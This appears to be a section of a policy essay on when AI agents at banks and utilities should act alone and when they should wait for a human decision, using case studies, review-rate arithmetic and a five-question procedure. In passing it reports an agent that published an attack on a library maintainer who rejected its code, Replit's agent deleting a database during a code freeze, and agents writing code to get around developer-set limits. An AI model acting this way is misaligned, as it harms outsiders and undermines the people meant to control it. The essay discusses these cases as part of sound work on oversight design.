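People sometimes notice a machine's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a software-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A fault had made the software show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the software had not used.

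Reviewers have also corrected mistakes in bulk. Michigan's staff rechecked the fraud findings that the state's computer had made alone, and the state reversed most of them. Collections staff had earlier let such findings stand, but their job did not include deciding whether anyone had committed fraud.

HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That is plausible if the loan officer has information the AI agent lacks, such as why an applicant missed three payments. An officer who sees only the agent's summary seems unlikely to make a better judgement than the agent.

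Independent information therefore seems to matter most, but it has to be relevant to the mistake. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study could read the CVs themselves, but nothing in the CVs could show that the AI's recommendations favoured one race.

The evidence on time is less direct, because none of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners adjusted how closely they checked an agent according to time pressure, trust and the consequences of the action. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. An officer with a long queue may approve a refusal because of fatigue or time pressure rather than anything about the applicant.

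Officers also need to be able to disagree with the AI without being penalized. Nevada's plan to investigate referees who revised the AI's rulings on unemployment benefits would have discouraged disagreement. The hotline also made disagreement harder by requiring a supervisor's approval, but staff still disagreed when they had reason to.

Feedback is hard to provide in lending because the bank eventually learns which approved borrowers default, but never whether refused applicants would have repaid. Officers could become better at avoiding bad loans while continuing to refuse good customers. The bank could partly correct this by having experienced colleagues reread a sample of refused applications without seeing the first officer's decision. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance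 and possible biases.

The bank could also have officers record a provisional decision before they see the agent's recommendation. It could test whether the officers catch mistakes by adding old applications with known errors to their queue.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an AI voice agent interviewed job applicants rather than recommending whom to hire. Between March and June 2025, a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to a human interviewer, the AI agent or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter then considered the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

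Applicants interviewed by the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a human. They were also more likely to start the job and still be in it a month later (5.42% of all applicants, compared with 4.62%). The company's recruiters had generally expected the AI to do worse. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

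The AI seems to have interviewed applicants more thoroughly. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews, and recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant failed to meet a requirement. In a survey that few applicants completed, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. However, 5% of applicants refused to continue talking to the AI, and 7% of its interviews had technical faults.

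When applicants in the Philippines could choose their interviewer, 78% took the AI. This is weak evidence of whether people would let a machine reject them, because the choice was only about the interview and the AI told applicants that a human would make the decision. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with a 2023 American survey, cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), in which about two-thirds of people said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. The AI's share may also have been raised by the way the choice was offered, since the AI phoned applicants who did not choose in time and asked which they wanted. Some applicants may have chosen it to get an earlier appointment.

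The experiment also can't show that the human decision protected anyone, because no group had a machine make the decision. It does show that a company can reserve the decision for a human and still have a machine do much of the work that precedes it. The recruiters had test results that did not come from the interviewer, and they gave the language test more weight when the AI had done the interview. The jobs were entry-level, and staying for a month is a modest measure of success. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study, which is relevant when weighing such favourable results.

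If applicants can choose their interviewer, an employer could treat choosing the AI as a sign of weakness, because applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same experiment. In the model, weaker applicants do worse when employers take the choice into account than when employers assign interviewers at random. The argument from respect supports letting applicants choose between a human and a machine, but the bank would have to hide the choice from whoever makes the decision, or applicants might be penalised for it.

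### How good a reviewer has to be

Even a careful reviewer can make things worse if the machine is usually right. Let *m* again be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is then

*h* = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

The first term is the mistakes the reviewer misses, and the second is those the reviewer adds. Review reduces the total only if *mc* is greater than (1 − *m*)*f*.

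Suppose the bank's agent is wrong 3% of the time and an officer corrects half of its mistakes. The review then helps applicants as a group only if the officer overturns fewer than about 1.5% of the correct decisions. If the agent's error rate drops to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.5%. So an officer whose reviews help applicants now may harm them once the agent improves, even if the officer is no worse at the job.

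The calculation also shows why it matters so much which decisions an officer reviews. If a quarter of them are wrong, an officer who corrects half of the wrong ones can overturn up to about 17% of the correct ones and still do more good than harm. An officer who reviews every decision spends most of the day on ones that were already right, and may wrongly overturn any of them.

### What 25 staff can do, and what two can do

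Suppose the bank receives 40,000 loan applications a month. Reviewing each one for six minutes takes 4,000 hours, which requires 25 full-time officers working 160 hours a month. At thirty seconds each, the work takes 333 hours and requires about two officers.

An officer with six minutes per file can read the payslips, compare them with the credit record and form an opinion, but has no time to phone the applicant or wait for a missing document. The officer handles 80 files in an eight-hour day, so attention may still flag. An officer with thirty seconds per file can read the agent's summary and catch an absurd figure, such as a monthly income of £400,000 for a part-time cleaner. That officer gets through 960 files a day and sees only the agent's account of each applicant. The bank might call this a human decision, but it would be very difficult to show that the officer could have decided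 differently.

Six minutes may also be too short if the agent gathers a lot of material. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews conducted by the AI as those conducted by humans. If review time at the bank also doubled, the bank would need 50 officers instead of 25.

The bank could instead use the two officers to review refusals on request. Their 333 hours would be enough for 1,000 reviews of 20 minutes each, including a phone call to the applicant. To compare the three arrangements, suppose the agent refuses 12,000 of the 40,000 applicants, 600 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves another 600. Suppose also that the refusal letters tell applicants what counted against them, which helps them spot mistakes, and that 1,000 ask for a review, of whom 250 were wrongly refused.

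The table uses invented rates for how well the officers do. With six minutes, they correct 50% of the mistakes they see and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions. With thirty seconds, the rates are 10% and 0.5%. With twenty minutes and the applicant on the phone, they are 80% and 4%. The second rate is higher here because a sympathetic story will sometimes persuade an officer to grant a bad loan.

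| | Every file, six minutes | Every file, thirty seconds | On request, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Full-time officers | 25 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Agent's mistakes corrected | 600 | 120 | 200 |
| New mistakes | 388 | 194 | 30 |
| Mistakes remaining, from 1,200 | 988 | 1,274 | 1,030 |

On these figures, the thirty-second review leaves applicants slightly worse off than no review. Review on request achieves most of the benefit of the six-minute review with about a twelfth of the staff. If 300 of the wrongly refused applicants asked for review instead of 250, the two officers would leave the same number of mistakes as the 25 officers.

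The result depends heavily on which applicants complain. If wrongly refused applicants were no more likely to complain than anyone else, only 50 of the 1,000 requests would be justified. The officers would correct 40 mistakes and make 38 new ones, a net reduction of only two in a month. Giving clear reasons for each refusal would then help applicants more than adding a third officer.

Review on request also does not help the 600 borrowers whose loans the agent should have refused, whereas the six-minute review would stop half of those loans. Review on request comes too late for a disconnection, so the electricity supplier should pay for careful review of every case. The supplier can afford this more easily than the bank because it disconnects far fewer homes than the bank has applicants.

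For decisions that can wait, the bank needs to know how many wrongly refused applicants never contest the refusal. In the example, 350 of the 11,000 uncontested refusals are wrong, or about 3%. The officers could estimate that share by rereading 300 of the uncontested refusals, chosen at random. This would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each and should turn up nine or ten mistakes. If they found 30 instead, that would mean more than 1,000 people a month are wrongly refused a loan and never contest it.

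## Other places to draw the line, and combined rules

The people-or-things rule treats refusing a loan and cutting off a family's electricity alike, because both actions affect people. Human review on request can work for the loan, but it comes too late for a family already without electricity. Whether an agent has to wait for a human could depend on other criteria: whether someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, whether it affects anyone besides the agent's principal, whether the principal authorised it, and whether the affected person can contest it in time.

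### What each criterion gets right and wrong

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for limiting AI in software security, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". That is true of the bank's server agents. If a bad update takes 30 seconds to roll back, the bank loses 30 seconds. The criterion fails worst when a household is disconnected, because restoring the supply doesn't undo a night without heating.

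A stricter definition avoids that mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the principal can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A power disconnection fails the last condition once the lights go out. But so does a loan refusal once the applicant has read the letter, so a rule based on this definition would restrict nearly every action that involves other people. Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file erased work that someone else had added since.

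A rule based on the size of the possible harm protects the bank's market forecasts, which the people-or-things rule leaves to the agent, and lets the supplier's agents send 40,000 small refunds. It works worst when many small harms add up, as when an agent takes 50p from each of a million accounts. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits, such as spending caps, for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together.

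A company could instead require a human decision whenever an action affects someone other than the principal. This has a precedent in the law on human agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that this law also covers third parties who deal with an agent. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has paid too little attention to those third parties.

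Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes an AI agent that submitted code to the programming library Matplotlib. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the code, the agent researched and wrote an attack on Shambaugh and published it on its blog. A duty to ask before affecting outsiders would have covered that post. The rule's worst failure is that it would also require a human to approve all 40,000 refunds. It also would not protect the principal, for example when a personal assistant deletes its user's wedding photographs.

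The authorisation criterion is good at stopping agents that exceed their instructions, as Replit's did when it deleted a database during a code freeze. Government guidance described in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* warns of "scope creep", in which an agent gains more access than its job requires. But the criterion gives no protection when the principal authorises the harm. If the bank tells its agent to refuse everyone from a certain postcode, every refusal is authorised. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that the person who gives permission may not be the person who needs a remedy.

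Contestability suits the refused loan if the applicant gets reasons and a prompt review, but it fails people who can't complain. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), contesting a decision often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many affected people lack. They may also have nowhere to complain. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents, mostly about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how a system records what its agent does, but only one clearly described how somebody could challenge an action. That one was a general design framework, not an account of a working agent. Companies may have unpublished complaint procedures, but those are little use to people who can't find them.

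### The ten actions again

Comparing these criteria requires a standard for calling a result wrong. The last column of the table uses this one: an agent should wait if a mistake could seriously harm someone before anybody corrected it, and otherwise it may act. This standard favours criteria that also depend on harm and remedy. Someone persuaded by the argument from respect might also want the agent to wait before refusing the loan.

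The ten actions and their conditions are the same as in the earlier classification, with these additions. The company has explicitly told its agents to take each action. The bank pays out approved loans at once and reviews contested refusals promptly. Nobody has checked whether the backup holds the only copy of anything. The threshold change is large, and the recruiter reads only the highest-ranked applications. "Reversible" means the company can restore the thing it changed.

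| Action | Reversible | Size of harm | Affects outsiders | Authorised | Contestable in time | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Delete an old backup | Wait | Depends | Depends | Act | Wait | Wait |
| Refuse a loan | Act | Wait | Wait | Act | Act | Act |
| Approve a loan | Wait | Wait | Wait | Act | Wait | Depends |
| Disconnect a household's electricity | Act | Wait | Wait | Act | Wait | Wait |
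| Change a fraud-detection threshold | Act | Depends | Wait | Act | Depends | Wait |
| Deactivate an employee's badge | Act | Depends | Wait | Act | Depends | Depends |
| Reroute water between mains | Act | Depends | Wait | Act | Wait | Depends |
| Rank job applicants for a recruiter | Act | Depends | Wait | Act | Wait | Wait |
| Delete a dormant photo account | Wait | Depends | Wait | Act | Wait | Wait |

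A rule based on reversibility wrongly allows the disconnection, the fraud threshold and the job ranking, and wrongly holds back loans that the borrower can easily afford. A rule based on authorisation allows all five actions that should wait, because it treats the company's instruction as sufficient in every case.

Asking whether an action affects outsiders has the opposite fault, because it makes the agent wait before replacing a lost badge, rerouting water in a routine way, or refusing a loan that an officer could reconsider later. A test based on the size of the harm also makes the agent wait before refusing the loan, and it gives no firm answer for six of the ten actions. Its results match those of the circumstances test, because both depend on how badly a mistake could change somebody's life.

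Drawing the line at contestability comes closest to the standard, partly because the two are similar. But it wrongly holds back affordable loans and routine water rerouting, which few people would want to contest.

### Banning fully autonomous agents

Another approach restricts the kind of agent that developers may build. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program; at the third, it chooses tools; at the fourth, it controls a series of steps; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

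Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between the top two levels. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. At the fifth, the agent writes its own code and might get around such a block in an unforeseen way. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this risk. They recall a false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They argue that humans should keep some control even if full autonomy could help correct human mistakes or artificial general intelligence would require it.

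This limit does little to protect a loan applicant. An agent with a fixed tool for refusing loans could refuse thousands of people without reaching the top level, while a server agent might reach it by writing a short script to restart a machine.

Where the line falls also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels applies the term to any model that creates and runs new code, which would cover today's coding agents. Elsewhere they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reserve the term for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) maintains that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet.

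The narrower version of Mitchell and colleagues' definition is more useful because it forbids only agents that can escape limits set by people. Any rule about particular actions needs protection against such agents. For example, if the bank removes its agent's tool for closing accounts but lets it write and run unrestricted code, the agent may be able to close accounts with a script.

### A written scope and a named human

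The Undark article, by the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, proposes that every agent have an "authority envelope", a written scope of what it may do, to whom, with what data and under what constraints. For email, the scope would name the kinds of message, the recipients and the purposes, and say when the agent must stop or ask, because permission to "use email" would be too vague. A publicly named person would authorise the scope, have the power to stop the agent, and answer for what it does, even outside the scope. Anyone affected could trace an action back to that person, so Shambaugh would have known whom to contact. In fact, the person behind the agent got in touch only later, and anonymously.

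*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a similar envelope for decisions that must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. Within it, the agent takes actions that the organisation can reverse soon enough, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable to the agent. The supplier's network agent could balance batteries this way.

Naming the wrong person could be unfair. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) argues that liability should move from users towards developers as users lose control, much as British law protects the occupant of a self-driving car. The named person should therefore be whoever sets the agent's scope, such as a director, rather than the employee on duty.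 Naming someone shouldn't release the company or the developer from liability.

However, the bank can still write a bad scope. If a director writes that the agent may refuse any applicant for any reason, the director is answerable for that rule, but it still harms the applicants.

### A combined procedure

Official guidance already combines criteria. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human involvement in decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable. Article 7 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider several factors before adding a use of AI to the high-risk category, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, and whether the law gives them effective redress.

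The procedure below is a synthesis of the rival criteria, not an existing standard, and it is untested. For each type of action, the company answers five questions:

1. Who outside the principal could the action affect? This includes people who depend on the thing, are near it or are inside it. The company follows the effects until someone else makes an independent choice.
2. How badly could a mistake harm the worst-affected person? Harm is serious if it threatens someone's health, safety, liberty, home or livelihood, or destroys something irreplaceable to them.
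3. How fully and quickly could anyone undo the harm to that person? Restoring the meter or the record isn't enough. As in Article 7, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.
4. How many people could it affect, counting every repetition since a human last approved the action?
5. What remedy exists? The affected person must be likely to notice the mistake and able to have someone correct it before the harm becomes serious.

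The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Any effect on outsiders is negligible, even in total | Restart the web server |
| Act and notify | A mistake would do minor harm that is easy to correct | Refund £4 to a customer |
| Act, with human review on request | The harm could become serious, but the person can get it corrected first | Refuse a loan |
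| Wait for a human decision | Serious harm could come before any correction, or smaller harms add up | Disconnect a household |

If the company can't answer a question, it chooses the stricter outcome. If waiting would be dangerous, the agent acts within limits that a named person set in advance. If the action affects no outsiders, the company may decide how much of its own property to risk, though a sensible bank would still want the agent to get approval before deleting its market forecasts.

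Notification is suitable only for minor harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks for approval after an irreversible action, it has notified people without giving them any control.

### Disconnecting a household's electricity

Suppose the supplier's account agent proposes to disconnect a home over a £640 debt. The bill names one customer, but disconnection would affect everyone who lives there, possibly including a baby or someone on a ventilator.

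A mistaken disconnection could be serious, because the household may lose heating, refrigerated medicine or the use of medical equipment. Restoring the power would not undo an illness caused by the outage. The harm to each person is no less serious because only a few people are affected. If the agent proposed 300 disconnections, each household would need its own decision, because their circumstances differ.

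The family's remedy is poor because they may not have opened the warning letters, and a complaint made on Friday evening may go unanswered until Monday. The AI therefore has to wait for a human decision.

The employee who decides needs to know whether the debt is correct, whether the notices arrived, who lives in the home, and whether a payment plan is possible. If nobody answers the phone, the employee can postpone the decision. If the household uses £150 of electricity a month, waiting another week costs the supplier about £35, which is little to spend on finding out whether someone depends on a ventilator.

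The same command can lead to other outcomes. If the owner of an empty warehouse has asked for the supply to be cut off, the agent may do so and notify the owner. If a sensor shows that a home's connection is about to catch fire, the agent should disconnect it at once, within preset limits, and an employee should phone the household immediately.

### Changing the fraud threshold

The bank's agent plans to lower the threshold, which would block 2,000 more legitimate payments a day. The change would affect the customers making those payments, the people waiting for the money, and the customers it would protect from fraud.

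Most of the blocked customers would lose only a minute, but some would suffer more. The bank can restore the old setting immediately and refund late fees, but it can't undo a missed train. If one wrongful block in 100 has serious consequences, the change causes 20 serious cases a day, or 600 in a 30-day month.

Letting customers release a payment by replying to a text message is a good remedy, but it is much less useful to someone abroad without a phone signal. The agent has to wait for a human decision because of the numbers involved and the gaps in the remedy.

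The employee tests the setting on recent payments, then decides on it as a whole. Customers must still be able to reach a person when the text message doesn't solve the problem.

The bank could let the agent make smaller changes alone, as long as its changes since the last human approval add no more than 200 wrongful blocks a day in total, or about two serious cases a day on the same assumption. The bank would need a similar limit on raising the threshold, because that exposes customers to more fraud. During a sudden attack at 3 a.m., the agent could apply the full change for two hours, and the old setting would then return automatically unless an employee had approved the new one. The change would wrongly block about 167 more payments in that time if payments were spread evenly through the day.

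### What the combination costs

The company has more chances to make a mistake with five questions than with one. If it answers each correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time, though not every wrong answer would change the outcome. Even a single criterion can be hard to apply. In *Can You Undo It?*, one of the two authors rated the reversibility of 148 agent tools with an AI's help, and only 75 of the ratings matched those in the pair's draft register. Most of the other 73 were stricter than the register's.

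Canada's experience shows how a company might distort the answers. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal decisions into four levels by their impact and how reversible and lasting it is. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that officials use to determine the level, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

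Suppose a project scores 95 of the 169 possible risk points, or 56%, which puts it at the third level. If the department gets at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The project then has about 81 points, or 48%, and falls to the second level, where no human has to decide. The person affected could therefore lose the guarantee of a human decision because the department improved its data and record-keeping.

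The tool also has officials choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never investigated whether its decisions are reversible can therefore score lower than one that knows its own are irreversible. The combined procedure does the opposite, but a company could still evade it by confidently describing every harm as minor.

The company can limit these problems by answering the questions once for each type of action, before the agent starts work. Employees who don't benefit from the result should check the answers, and a named director should sign them. Engineers can then turn each outcome into a fixed rule in the permission system. The agent could ask for a stricter outcome when it notices something unusual, such as a letter mentioning a ventilator, but it could never choose a more lenient one.

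This takes time, and the answers go out of date whenever another program starts using the same record. Huang and Zhou warn that a classification blocks safe actions if it is too coarse and becomes a burden to maintain if it is too fine.

### When a simple rule is better

A simple rule is better when serious mistakes are possible and human decisions take little staff time. The supplier disconnects few homes, so it can forbid its agents to disconnect any home over a debt unless an employee has decided to. New staff can learn this rule quickly, and an auditor can check disconnections against the employees' records. Letting the agent handle the easiest cases would save little staff time, and someone would have to decide which cases were easy.

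A simple rule also helps when the company applying it has a strong reason to give self-serving answers and outsiders can't easily check them. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, a platform can't avoid having a human decide on a suspension by arguing that it is brief or easy to reverse.

A small organisation may be better off with the simple people-or-things rule. A landlord with six flats might let an agent compare insurance prices and organise receipts, but require it to ask before doing anything that affects a tenant. The agent would ask only a few times a week, so the landlord would have time to consider each request. The landlord would still need a separate rule for the building, because an agent might turn off the boiler to save gas without recognising that this affects a tenant.
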